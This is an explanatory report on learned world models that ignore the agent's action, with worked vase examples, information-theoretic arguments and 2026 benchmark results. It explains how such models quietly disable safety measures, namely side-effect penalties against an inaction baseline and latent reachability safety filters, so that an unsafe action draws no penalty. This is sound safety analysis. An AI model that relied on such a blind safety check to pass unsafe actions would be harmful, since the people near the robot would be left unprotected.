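# World models that ignore actions, and the safety measures that depend on comparing actions

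## What does it mean for a world model to ignore actions?

In machine learning, a *world model* is a learned function that predicts how an environment will change, based on its current state and an agent's possible action. Engineers build world models so that a robot, a game-playing program or a driving system can predict what an action will do before taking it. This only helps if the prediction depends on the action. Some models predict well but give almost the same future for every action. That is a problem for planning and for several AI safety proposals, which judge an action by comparing its predicted outcome with that of an alternative.

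### The parts of a world model and their uses

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the vocabulary, which comes from control theory and reinforcement learning. A *state* is the condition of the environment at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the arm and the cup. An *action* is what the agent does at that moment, such as a motor command. A *policy* is the rule that picks actions, usually by giving each one a probability based on what the agent has observed so far. The *transition function* is the environment's rule, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. Nobody knows this rule exactly for a kitchen, so engineers fit an approximation to recordings of states, actions and what came next. That approximation is a world model in the sense used here, though the term is now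 also used more loosely for video predictors that receive no action.

The *behaviour policy* is the rule that a person or program, often an expert doing a task well, used to choose the actions in the recordings. *Coverage* is how much of the range of state and action combinations the recordings contain.

A camera provides pixels, not the state itself. Many world models therefore start with an encoder that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and make their predictions there. A *joint-embedding predictive model*, or JEPA, predicts the latent state of the next observation without generating an image. The largest so far, from *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), was trained at Meta on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. A fixed encoder turns camera frames into features, and a predictor of up to 8 billion parameters uses those features, the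 robot's joint positions and its actions to predict the features of the next frame. The training loss is the absolute difference between predicted and actual features. Half of it comes from single steps and half from longer runs in which the model takes its own earlier predictions as input.

RoboJEPA is designed for planning. An operator supplies a picture of the finished scene, and the system searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted latent state ends closest to it. Researchers also use world models to evaluate robot policies, running a policy inside the model instead of on hardware. The policy picks an action from a generated image, the model generates the next image, and the two alternate until the task ends. *RoboWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 between scores obtained this way and a real-world leaderboard, over eight policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies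 in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) applied the method to safety testing by altering starting scenes to provoke dangerous behaviour.

World models are also used to check a robot's actions for safety while it works. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm lift an open bag of Skittles. Their safety filter predicted outcomes in latent space and replaced the proposed motion when the bag was about to reach a state from which no later action could prevent a spill. More recently, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) measured how many safe actions such filters block along with the unsafe ones.

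### A robot, a vase and three questions

The example used throughout is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a robot carries a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Here the robot's two actions are to wait, which never harms the vase, and to take a short cut, which always breaks it. The behaviour policy rarely took the short cut, so it makes up only 2% of the training data.

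Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a note on a UCLA site, calls them association, intervention and counterfactual, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining.

Association is about what usually follows. In the robot's logs, the vase breaks in 2% of all runs, and in every run where the robot took the short cut. Intervention is about what would follow if the robot took the short cut now on our instruction, regardless of what the behaviour policy would have selected. A counterfactual is about how an episode that is already over would have gone if something had been different. If the robot took the short cut on Tuesday and the vase broke, we can ask whether the vase would have survived that same Tuesday if the robot had waited. It might have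 broken anyway, for example if a cat was on the shelf.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that for almost all causal systems, data from a lower level are not enough on their own to answer higher-level questions. Such data can be enough under extra conditions, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, state the condition that matters most for world models. If the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the recorded history contains, then predicting from the action gives the same answer as setting it. Driving logs can easily break this condition. For example, if drivers brake for pedestrians the camera has not picked up, a model fitted to the logs may predict that pedestrians appear after braking.

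A training loss tests a model at the level of association. In the standard form that Zhu gives, training raises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded next observation, given the history and the recorded action, summed over the data. Each term scores the prediction for the action the agent took at that moment. The sum has no terms for actions the agent didn't take, because the recording has no outcomes for them. Each recorded pair of state and action counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so in the vase data, 98 of every 100 terms concern waiting.

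A low loss can support answers about interventions only if the condition on hidden information holds and the data cover the action in question. Counterfactuals require more than this. In one of the scenes that Zhang and colleagues use, a car pulls out of a side street late in the recording. A driving model that receives only the earlier frames and a new trajectory has no information showing that the car will appear, and it leaves the car out of its prediction. The safety measures in this report mostly need the middle level, interventions: what would happen if the agent took one action, and what would happen if it took another.

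### Insensitivity comes in degrees

A world model is *action-insensitive* when changing only the action changes its predictions too little compared with how much it would change the real outcome. If the vase is already broken, waiting and taking the short cut both leave it broken, so a model that predicts the same outcome for both is correct.

A raw measure of response therefore needs careful interpretation. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) hold a state fixed, replace the recorded action with others from a fixed set and average how far the model's output moves. They point out that a low score does not necessarily mean the prediction is wrong. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) address this problem with a simulator. They reset it to the same starting point, apply a slightly different action and record the true change.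 Their score is the size of the error in the predicted change divided by the size of the true change, so a perfect response scores 0 and no response scores 1. A change in the opposite direction or a gross overreaction scores above 1.

According to Nam and colleagues, a model that is fully insensitive to actions predicts the average of what follows each action, weighted by how often the behaviour policy takes that action in that state. For the vase, this average is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, so the model predicts a 2% chance of breakage for both the short cut and waiting.

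Between that model and a perfect one lies a range, and a single number b, the *response fraction*, can describe it. Let the prediction be a blend, with weight b on the true outcome of the action and weight 1 − b on the average over the data. Then:

- for waiting, the predicted chance of breakage is 0.02(1 − b)
- for the short cut, it is b + 0.02(1 − b)

Subtracting the first prediction from the second leaves b, whereas the true difference between the two actions is 1. With b at 0.1, the model predicts a 1.8% chance of breaking the vase for waiting and 11.8% for the short cut, which is in fact certain to break it. This model would score 1 − b, or 0.9, on the measure of Gaggar and colleagues. The blend is a simplification, because a real model's response will vary with the state and the action, and one number cannot record that.

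### Everywhere, somewhere, or the wrong way

A model can ignore actions more or less everywhere. *ActSWM* (Gan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this context collapse. Recent frames are so informative about what comes next that the predictor stops using the action. One small JEPA trained on Minecraft recordings was rolled forward 32 steps. Its predicted futures had a similarity of 0.972 to the real one when it received the real actions, and 0.970 when every action was set to zero.

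Other models respond to actions in some states and hardly at all in others. In a simulated task called Push-T, an agent has to push a block into position. Whenever the expert was far from the block, it moved towards it, so the data rarely show any other action in those states. Nam and colleagues found that a model trained on these runs responded less to actions in those states, where the goal had left the expert little choice. I expect this patchy kind to be harder to notice than the first, because the model will pass most spot checks.

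A third possibility is that the model responds clearly to actions, but in the wrong way. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) separates two requirements on a prediction: the next state must be plausible, and the given action must be able to produce it. A fully insensitive model can predict plausible states, but it can't distinguish which action leads to which state. A model that responds the wrong way may also predict plausible states, but it attaches them to the wrong actions. In the vase example, it would predict more breakage from waiting than from taking the short cut.

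Mootz and colleagues study a related fault that is easy to confuse with these. An encoder may map a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state, and a filter that reads only the latent state must treat them alike. Action insensitivity is a failure to distinguish two actions in the same state, rather than two states under the same action, and it can occur even when the encoder loses no information.

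Some world models in current use do not ignore actions entirely. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes one that was given only a first image and a policy's sequence of actions, and was tested with six policies on the same 90 sessions. If the actions had made no difference, all six policies would have had about the same predicted success rate. Instead, the predicted rates tracked the real ones with a correlation of 0.983, so the model must respond to actions. It could still ignore them in a few states, because an average over 90 sessions can hide those failures.

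### Why prediction error does not tell them apart

In the vase example, we can measure the prediction error by averaging, over the training data, the squared difference between the predicted chance of breakage and what actually happens. The data is 98% waiting and 2% taking the short cut.

| Model | Predicted breakage, waiting | Predicted breakage, short cut | Difference | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
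| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 0 |
| Half response (b = 0.5) | 1% | 51% | 50 points | 0.0049 |
| Imprecise but responsive | 14% | 86% | 72 points | 0.0196 |
| Fully insensitive (b = 0) | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 0.0196 |
| Wrong direction | 2% | 0% | −2 points | 0.0204 |

The imprecise model has the same error as the fully insensitive one, but it separates the two actions by 72 points, while the insensitive model does not separate them at all. The half-response model has a quarter of the imprecise model's error but separates the actions less well. The model that predicts more danger for the safer action has only about 4% more error than the insensitive model.

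A model can also have a low average error if it ignores actions only in some situations. If 100 such rooms are equally common in the data, a model with b = 0.9 in every room has an average error of 0.000196, the same as a model that is perfect in 99 rooms and completely insensitive to actions in the last.

Gaggar and colleagues measured something similar. They retrained only the predictor of an existing world model, once on expert demonstrations and once on demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. Both versions predicted the state with similar error, but the version trained with noise predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% more accurately in a pushing task and about 48% more accurately in a peg-insertion task. These are early results from two simulated tasks.

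Prediction error can be a useful guide. Zholus and colleagues found that it tracked planning success closely across the RoboJEPA models. Those models, however, share an encoder and a training recipe, and differ mainly in size and computing power. Lower error may well go with a better response to actions within such a family, but it does not in the vase table, which compares models that fail in different ways.

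### What the safety measures compute

The safety measures that depend on comparing actions take one of two general forms. F(s, a) denotes the world model's prediction when the agent takes action a in state s.

One way to compare actions is to measure the difference between their outcomes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a very passive policy, such as having a robot stand still. By the time of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), most approaches to side effects used an inaction baseline like this. Roughly, the penalty for action a is the distance between F(s, a) and F(s, no-op), where "no-op" means doing nothing.

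The other form is a maximum over all available actions. A safety filter such as the one Nakamura and colleagues built gives each predicted outcome a safety value V and takes the largest V(F(s, a)). If that value is below zero, the model predicts no escape from state s.

If F returns the same prediction for every action, the distance is always zero, so no action draws a penalty. The maximum equals the value of any action, so it no longer shows whether a safe choice exists or which one it is. If F is only partly insensitive to actions, the measures shrink but don't vanish. For example, if the penalty is the difference in predicted breakage, the robot's penalty for taking the short cut is b when it should be 1. These results follow from the formulas, not from experiments. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), one of the main proposals of the difference form,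 computed its baseline with a simulator of the environment, which responds to actions by construction. The problem can arise only when a learned model replaces the simulator.

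## Why would a model trained to predict learn to ignore actions?

A world model learns to use actions only as far as they improve its predictions on the recordings. When the recorded actions were predictable, that improvement is small, and sometimes zero. A model may also ignore actions because of the training target, the camera, the way it receives actions, or facts missing from the recordings.

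### What a model loses by ignoring the action

The usual score for a model that outputs probabilities is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and zero if it was 1.

Let β(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) the true probability that s′ comes next. Averaging over the policy's actions gives

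p_β(s′ | s) = Σ_a β(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

Now take any predictor g(s′ | s) that does not use the action. Its average loss on the recordings exceeds that of a perfect model by the average of log [p(s′ | s, a) / g(s′ | s)]. Multiplying and dividing by p_β inside the logarithm splits this excess in two:

excess loss = average of log [p(s′ | s, a) / p_β(s′ | s)] + average of log [p_β(s′ | s) / g(s′ | s)]

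The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far g is from p_β. It is never negative, and it is zero when g equals p_β. The best predictor that ignores the action is therefore p_β, the policy-weighted average described earlier, which Nam and colleagues call behaviour prediction. Its excess loss is the first term, the *conditional mutual information* I(next state; action | state), which is the number of bits the action adds about the next state when the current state is known.

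Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proved this equality for any distribution over actions that an evaluator chooses. If the evaluator chooses the behaviour policy, the equality gives the increase in training loss from ignoring actions, as long as no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) has the same result outside world models, for a classifier that gains one more input.

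In the vase example, the best predictor that ignores the action gives the 2% chance of breakage worked out earlier.

- When the robot waits (98% of steps), the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.98 and loses 0.029 bits.
- When it takes the short cut (2% of steps), the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.02 and loses 5.64 bits.

The average loss is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 = 0.141 bits per step. A perfect model has zero loss here, so using the action can reduce the loss by at most 0.141 bits per step. That maximum would be 1 bit if half the steps took the short cut, and 0.011 bits if one in a thousand did.

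Squared error behaves the same way. *Beyond Prediction Gain* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding identity, in which knowing the action lowers the best achievable error by the average squared distance between the predictions with and without it. For the vase, this reduction is 0.0196, the error of the fully insensitive model in the earlier table.

If a planner uses the same model and considers waiting and the short cut equally often, the model's average loss is (0.029 + 5.64) / 2, or about 2.84 bits per query, twenty times its loss in training. Yu's theorem covers this case too, because the evaluator may pick a distribution over actions that differs from the one in the recordings.

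### When the behaviour policy always does the same thing

If the behaviour policy takes only one action in each state, averaging over its actions changes nothing, so p_β(s′ | s) equals p(s′ | s, a) for every recorded step. The ratio inside the first logarithm is then 1, and the conditional mutual information is zero. More generally, the information the action adds about the next state cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action given the current state, which is close to zero for a nearly deterministic expert.

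When the mutual information is zero, a model that uses the action correctly and a model that ignores it have exactly the same loss. The architecture, starting weights and training procedure then determine which one training produces. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why video models trained on successful demonstrations tend to show an expert-like future whatever the command. The more precisely a task has to be done, the less an expert's actions vary, so the best demonstrations may contain the least evidence about what other actions would do.

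Bateman and colleagues also proved that the conditional mutual information is an upper limit on how much better a model can predict when it receives the action than when it has to average over actions. Both quantities are calculated over the same states and policy, so the theorem only limits the improvement on expert-like data. The model will do no better on unfamiliar actions only if it does not generalise beyond its data, and some models may generalise. For example, a model that has learned how arms move in one part of a table might apply this correctly in another part where the expert never varied its actions.

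### A history that gives the action away

Most world models receive several past frames, which can reveal what the agent is about to do. Suppose the robot always turns towards the short cut one frame before taking it. A model that receives this frame can predict the broken vase without the action, so the gain from using the action falls from 0.141 bits to zero.

Such a model's predictions follow what the behaviour policy was about to do, instead of staying at a flat 2%. It predicts a broken vase after the turn even if the planner is evaluating waiting, and an intact vase before the turn even if the planner is evaluating the short cut. These predictions may look accurate to anyone who compares them with recordings.

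Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a recording of a two-armed robot handling a battery. The grippers are already in contact with the material, so a single frame shows the contact and the stage of the task, which makes the next motion easy to guess. How far an episode has progressed can also make the next action easier to guess. Longer histories make the problem worse, because each extra frame can only reduce the uncertainty about the next action. The context collapse that Gan and colleagues described in a Minecraft model fits this account.

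### Training targets that already contain the action's effect

A joint-embedding predictive model has a further weakness, because its target comes from an encoder that has seen the recorded future. Radha and Goktas (2026) argue in *UWM-JEPA* that this future already contains the action's effect, so the predictor can match the target without using its action input.

Radha and Goktas tested this with a predictor in which the action's influence is easy to measure. One learned matrix, H₀, updates the latent state regardless of the action. A second, H₁, is multiplied by the action, which takes one of five values from −2 to 2, and added to the first. After training on targets from recorded futures, H₁ was only about 3% of the size of H₀, so all five actions led to nearly the same prediction. They then restarted a simulator from the recorded state, ran it with a freshly sampled sequence of actions,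 and trained the predictor to match the encoding of that new future instead. The two matrices ended up equally large, with a ratio of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.15 over three training runs.

Every model that learns from recordings, including one that predicts pixels, has a target that contains the action's effect. If that target varies with the action in a way the history does not reveal, ignoring the action raises the loss, by the identity above. In a joint-embedding model, however, the encoder is also learning. It can lower the loss by leaving the action's effect out of the latent state, and then the action no longer helps the predictor. This would explain the result, though the experiment does not isolate this cause. Sampling fresh actions also makes them impossible to guess from the history, and that alone raises the mutual information if the original actions were predictable.

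The new targets did not get every architecture to use the actions. In a follow-up test, the model had to predict the sign of a hidden velocity five steps ahead. The version with the two matrices was right 77% of the time when given the correct actions and 64% when given wrong ones. A recurrent network of about the same size, trained on the same kind of targets, was right 53% of the time whichever actions it was given, because it always gave the more common answer. A recurrent network trained directly on the velocity question reached 96%, so the action inputs were usable. All of these tests ran on small simulated systems, such as an oscillator.

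### Backgrounds, other agents and coarse observations

A camera records weather, lighting, traffic and other people, most of which the agent's next action cannot change. Chen, Wang and Li point out in *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) that a model trained to predict the complete future uses capacity and training effort on all of this, although it makes no difference to the choice between actions.

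An independent background doesn't change the mutual information. In the vase room, knowing the action still reduces the loss by 0.141 bits per step when leaves are moving outside the window. But if the leaves add 1,000 bits per frame to the loss, that reduction is only about one part in 7,000 of the total. A model with unlimited capacity and training would still learn to use the action, but a limited one may reduce its loss more by predicting the leaves slightly better.

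Chen and colleagues built an extreme case from four standard simulated control tasks. They added 64 randomly drifting variables that no action affects to the 5 to 24 numbers that describe each task. They mixed all of these numbers so that every number the model received contained some of the drift. Models trained directly on the differences between actions ranked actions better than models trained to predict whole futures. This result supports the claim about wasted capacity, but it does not show that the whole-future models ignored the action altogether.

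The observations can also fail to show the action's effect. If the camera is so coarse that a cracked vase looks the same as an intact one, knowing the action that cracked it doesn't help the model predict the next image. If the frames are close together, a vase that the robot knocks in one frame may not hit the floor until twenty frames later, and training a model to predict one frame at a time gives it little reward for connecting the two events.

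This route has less direct evidence than the others. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) has the closest result, from simulated objects that pass an effect from one to the next. The model could learn which object acts directly on which if observations were frequent enough, but otherwise it could learn only which objects an effect eventually reaches.

### Actions inferred from video

Most video comes without a record of motor commands. To use it, researchers train a model to infer a *latent action*, a short code for what changed between frames, and then train a world model to generate future frames from the first frame and this code. The world model can learn to ignore the code, even though the code for a real clip contains a good deal of information about the future and ignoring it should make the model's predictions worse.

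In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) started with a video model already trained on large amounts of robot and human footage. The model could produce a plausible future from the first frame alone, while the new connections that carried the latent action began with random weights. They found that training suppressed these connections instead of improving them. They call this posterior collapse, the usual term for a generative model that stops using its latent code.

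In one example clip, a robot's left arm picks up a tissue. After 2,000 training steps, the model generated an arm reaching for a cup instead. It did the same when the latent action came from a version of the clip in which nothing moved. A second model was trained on pairs of clips with the same first frame but different motion. After 2,000 steps, it kept the arm still for the motionless clip but showed it reaching for the cup for the moving one. It got both right by 13,000 steps. The comparison covers one clip early in training, so it doesn't show whether the first model would eventually have learned to use the latent action.

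Latent actions can also improve prediction by carrying a copy of the future frame if the code has too much capacity. Zhou and colleagues warn that the code may also encode the current state or how far the episode has progressed. A world model can respond strongly to such a code without having learned what any motor command would do.

### Actions that are also evidence about the world

A robot's operator may act on information that the recording omits, like the drivers who brake for pedestrians the camera has not picked up. Suppose the operator takes the short cut only after a colleague has moved the vase off camera. Then every recorded short cut is harmless, and a model trained on the recordings will predict that short cuts are safe. The recorded action affects what follows, but it is also evidence that the vase has gone. An omitted factor that influences both the action and the outcome,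 such as the vase's position, is called a *hidden confounder*.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, illustrates the problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Suppose a model is trained on the expert's choices and their outcomes, but isn't told where the prize was. Every choice in its training data is followed by a prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box is chosen. For an agent that doesn't know where the prize is, the correct probability is 1/2 for either box.

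The model errs by treating the agent's own choice as if the expert had made it. The expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so when the agent opens box 1, the model becomes certain that the prize is inside, even though the agent's choice is no evidence of where the prize is. The correct calculation keeps the probability of each location at one half after the agent has chosen, and then averages over the two locations. Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken certainty a self-delusion. They were mainly concerned with sequence models that generate actions and then use them as evidence, including language models that treat their own earlier statements as facts.

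They also simulated a game with five slot machines and an expert who usually picked the best one. An agent that treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. An agent that learned only from the results of its choices settled on the best machine in all three.

The box example is also a case of action insensitivity. In any particular room, one box holds the prize and the other holds the frog, but the model predicts the same outcome for both. The outcome never varies in the data, so the mutual information between action and outcome is zero.

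Hidden confounding can also make a model respond too strongly to actions. Yu describes two worlds in which a demonstrator sees a hidden coin and chooses action 1 for heads and action 0 for tails. In the first world, the action determines the outcome, while in the second, the coin determines it and the action has no effect. Both worlds produce identical recordings, in which the action carries one bit of information about the outcome. A model trained on them will respond strongly to the action, which is correct in the first world and wrong in the second.

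*WhatIf* (2026), which studies robot manipulation, notes that missing information causes confounding only if the behaviour policy used it. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that many tabletop robots and fully recorded simulators avoid this problem because the recorded history contains everything the controller knew. Human video is harder because the person saw more than the camera did and another model had to infer the actions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same risk in systems built from several language-model modules, where a hidden factor can influence both what one module does and what happens later.

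Resani and Shi built the problem into a simulation. During training, a hidden context gave irrelevant variables a correlation of 0.95 with the action. One of their models had to select the variable that the action directly affects from four objects and three irrelevant variables. It selected an irrelevant variable in every test case.

### Which of these faults would more data fix?

*Shortcut learning* is when a model relies on a cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, an image classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them can fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. A world model takes a similar shortcut when it predicts from what the behaviour policy usually does. This shortcut is harder to detect because it keeps working on any new recording of the same policy and fails only when something else chooses the actions.

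The table compares the routes by the incentive the training loss provides and what more recordings from the same policy and camera would add. The last column follows from the arguments above, not from experiments on each route.

| Route | Gain from using the action | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy always takes the same action | None | No |
| Policy rarely takes another action | Small | Yes, but slowly |
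| History reveals the action | Little or none | Only where the policy breaks its habits |
| Encoder leaves out the action's effect | Little or none | Probably not |
| Background dominates the loss | Unchanged, but a tiny share of the total | Yes, with enough capacity and training |
| Observations too coarse | None if the effect is invisible | No |
| Pretrained model disregards inferred actions | Possibly large | Unclear, since the fault is in the optimisation |
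| Hidden confounder | Misleading, whether large or small | No |

When the policy sometimes varies, the evidence for using the action grows with the data. Over a thousand steps of vase data, which contain about 20 short cuts, the model that uses the action has an advantage of 0.141 bits per step, or 141 bits in total. It has no advantage even over a million steps if the policy never takes the short cut. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) argues more optimistically that, without hidden confounders, an ordinary model can learn the true effects of actions from enough varied recordings.

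Ortega and colleagues state that confounding is "not a problem of data sparsity". The expert's hidden knowledge would distort even a dataset that contained every possible sequence of actions and observations. Correcting the distortion requires something more, such as a record of what the expert knew, an assumption about that knowledge, or actions chosen independently of it.

Yu shows how much an agent can learn from a single trial of the right kind. In the example, an agent has two actions, and the recordings contain only the first, which always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. Whatever a learner concludes from the recordings, in one of the two worlds its average reward will be at least 1/4 lower than the best choice would give. Trying the second action once reveals which world the agent is in.

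Bateman and colleagues measured the effect of more expert data in Push-T, the simulated block-pushing task. They tested their models on a weak policy's actions and scored how much of the pusher's true position the predicted images recovered. Going from 3,000 expert episodes to 300,000 raised this score from 0.267 to 0.275, which is within the margin of error, while the score for the block rose from 0.322 to 0.400. Adding 500 episodes with deliberately varied actions to the original 3,000 raised the pusher's score to 0.485.

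## How common is the problem in current world models?

The evidence does not establish how common the problem is. Most of it comes from three studies published between July and October 2026, which tested versions of a Minecraft model, six robot models and a mixed group of eight models on simulated tasks. All three found models that responded too weakly or wrongly to some actions, but they measured this in different ways.

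### Two sets of actions, one future

Gan and colleagues, who named context collapse, began with LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small joint-embedding model that learns from pixels. They trained several versions of it on recorded Minecraft play, along with their own variant, ActSWM.

To test a version, they encoded a stretch of recorded frames as context, usually 32, and rolled the model forward 32 steps twice. One rollout received the player's recorded actions. The other received zeros, which means no keys pressed and no camera movement. They then measured the cosine similarity between each predicted latent state and the encoding of what really came next. This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The results at step 31 were:

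| Model | Recorded actions | All-zero actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, 3 frames of context | 0.239 | 0.244 | −0.005 |
| LeWM, 32 frames of context | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.001 |
| LeWM, 32 frames, trained on multi-step rollouts | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.002 |
| LeWM, multi-step training and a trainable action readout | 0.698 | 0.106 | 0.592 |
| ActSWM | 0.923 | 0.163 | 0.760 |

In the first three rows, similarity to the true future rises from 0.239 to 0.972 while the gap stays at about zero. More context and better training made the model far more accurate without making it use the actions.

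The top row is some evidence against the idea that a long history causes the collapse, because a model with only three frames of context also had no gap. But its predictions were so poor by step 31 that it may have lost the effect of the actions along with everything else.

### How ActSWM forces a response

ActSWM keeps the multi-step prediction loss and a term from LeWM that stops the latent states from bunching together. It adds two more losses.

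The *hinge loss* compares the rollout under recorded actions with the rollout under zeros. At each of 12 predicted steps it equals

max(0, cosine similarity of the two rollouts − 0.7)

so it is zero when the similarity is 0.7 or less, and grows in proportion above that.

The *readout loss* uses a small network that takes two adjacent latent states and tries to recover the action that led from one to the other. Its weights are random and fixed, so training can reduce its error only by changing the latent states. Suppose the network's output changes by at most L times any change in its input. If two actions differ by d, and the network recovers them with errors ε₁ and ε₂, then the two pairs of latent states must be at least (d − ε₁ − ε₂)/L apart. A trainable network could instead become more sensitive to tiny differences and leave the latent states where they were. The version with a trainable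 readout still opened a gap of 0.592, but its similarity to the true future fell to 0.698.

The gap of 0.760 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hinge loss trains the model on the same contrast that the test measures. The test doesn't show whether ActSWM can tell turning left from turning right.

It also doesn't show that 0.163 is the correct similarity. Gan and colleagues did not run the game with zero actions, so the true future of a player who stands still is unknown. In a clip where the player hardly moved, the two futures should be nearly the same, but the hinge loss penalises any similarity above 0.7.

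Gan and colleagues also took footage from three other games and searched for the actions that would bring each model's rollout closest to a real later frame. They then measured what share of the keys the player had pressed appeared among the recovered actions. In Grand Theft Auto V, this share rose from 5% with LeWM to 76% with ActSWM. In Apex Legends it fell from 58% to 27%, even though the search improved on random actions 16.5 times as much with ActSWM as with LeWM. The 16.5 figure is uncertain because the two models' latent distances may not be on the same scale, and there were only 15 clips per game. Still, the Apex result suggests that a model can respond more to actions while getting their effects wrong.

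### Did the stronger response help with planning?

Gan and colleagues also used LeWM and ActSWM to plan in Minecraft. The planner received a series of target images from a reference run. It sampled 512 candidate action sequences, kept the 64 that the model predicted would come closest to the targets, sampled again around those, and repeated this for six rounds. It then carried out the first part of the best plan and planned again.

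| Task | LeWM | ActSWM |
|---|---|---|
| Place a torch | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mine a stone block | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Build a pillar | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

If the trials are treated as independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for the stone task, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the pillar task it is about 0.08, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. There was no difference on the torch task. Each model also came from a single training run, and another run might have produced a better or worse model.

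In each task, the planner chose from only four or five prepared action sequences, such as attacking while looking down. This may be why LeWM did so well with the torch, because a planner choosing from a few sensible options can succeed even if the model hardly distinguishes them.

### Six robot models against a simulator

The Minecraft test has no record of what the other actions would have done. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to produce that record. Its benchmark, WorldEcho, contains 1,750 queries across 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Each query gives a world model a starting view, an instruction and a sequence of actions. Some of the sequences fail at the task. The simulator runs the same actions from the same state, and the benchmark compares the model's video with the simulator's.

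The actions come from five sources:

- an expert's own actions in that situation
- an expert's actions from a different starting state
- expert actions with small changes
- actions that a learned policy chose
- actions sampled from the wider range that the robot can carry out

Chen and colleagues tested six models: CtrlWorld, Cosmos-Predict2.5, Cosmos3, DreamDojo, Motus and LingBotVA. All six had been trained on robot or similar physical data, and the team trained each further on expert demonstrations from the simulator.

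The benchmark measures ignored or misread commands separately from visual breakdown. To measure how closely a video follows the commands, a separate network estimates each gripper's position and rotation from the video. The score is the distance between the resulting path and the simulator's, allowing for differences in timing. The network's estimates were off by an average of 3.3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees on the simulator's own videos. Four automatic checks detect visual breakdown in the form of blurred images, jerky motion, missing grippers and distorted arms. The headline score combines the two measures by giving any video that fails a check a fixed error of 0.3.

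Compared with expert actions, the other four kinds raised the errors of all six models:

| Measure | Rise on non-expert actions |
|---|---|
| Gripper path error | 0.010 to 0.035 m |
| Videos failing a visual check | 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points |
| Combined error | 0.022 to 0.048 m |

The distances are in metre equivalents because they also include rotation. The rise in path error is large for these models, whose errors averaged between 0.019 and 0.057 over all 1,750 queries. Each failed video is assigned a fixed error of 0.3, so the extra visual failures alone could add roughly 0.01 to 0.02 to the combined error. A reader who looked only at the combined error would therefore overestimate how badly the models follow commands.

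The two faults don't always occur together. Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest path error of the six models, at 0.019, but 13% of its videos failed a visual check. Only 4% of LingBotVA's videos failed, but its path error was 0.047. Its wrong motion would be harder for a person to spot because its videos looked sound more often.

### Are the robot models ignoring the commands?

Some current world models clearly ignore actions in individual cases. In one task, the commands turned the robot's right wrist, but in Cosmos-Predict2.5's video the gripper stayed almost at its starting angle. DreamDojo made much the same error with the left wrist in a block-stacking task. Both videos passed all the visual checks.

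Other cases look more like the behaviour prediction described earlier. In a task with a shoe box, the simulator kept the grippers to the sides of the box, but Cosmos3 moved them towards it. LingBotVA similarly moved the grippers towards a basket. An expert doing these tasks would normally reach for the box or the basket, so the models may have been continuing the usual demonstration. Chen and colleagues picked these examples after looking at the errors, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

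The path error can't show how often a model ignores commands either, because the error is high both when the model ignores a command and when it moves the arm too far or in the wrong direction. Counting the ignored commands would require comparing the model's predictions for several actions from the same state.

Path error agrees fairly well with human judgement. On 40 clips, its correlation with people's ratings of how well the motion matched was −0.83 (95% confidence interval −0.91 to −0.68). The visual checks caught only 50% to 80% of the clips that people failed, depending on the check, in samples of 15 clips each, so the true rate of visual breakdown is probably higher than the reported one.

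WorldEcho's main limitation for these safety measures is that it scores the path of the grippers and not what happens to the objects. A model could follow every arm command perfectly and still show the vase intact after the arm has hit it.

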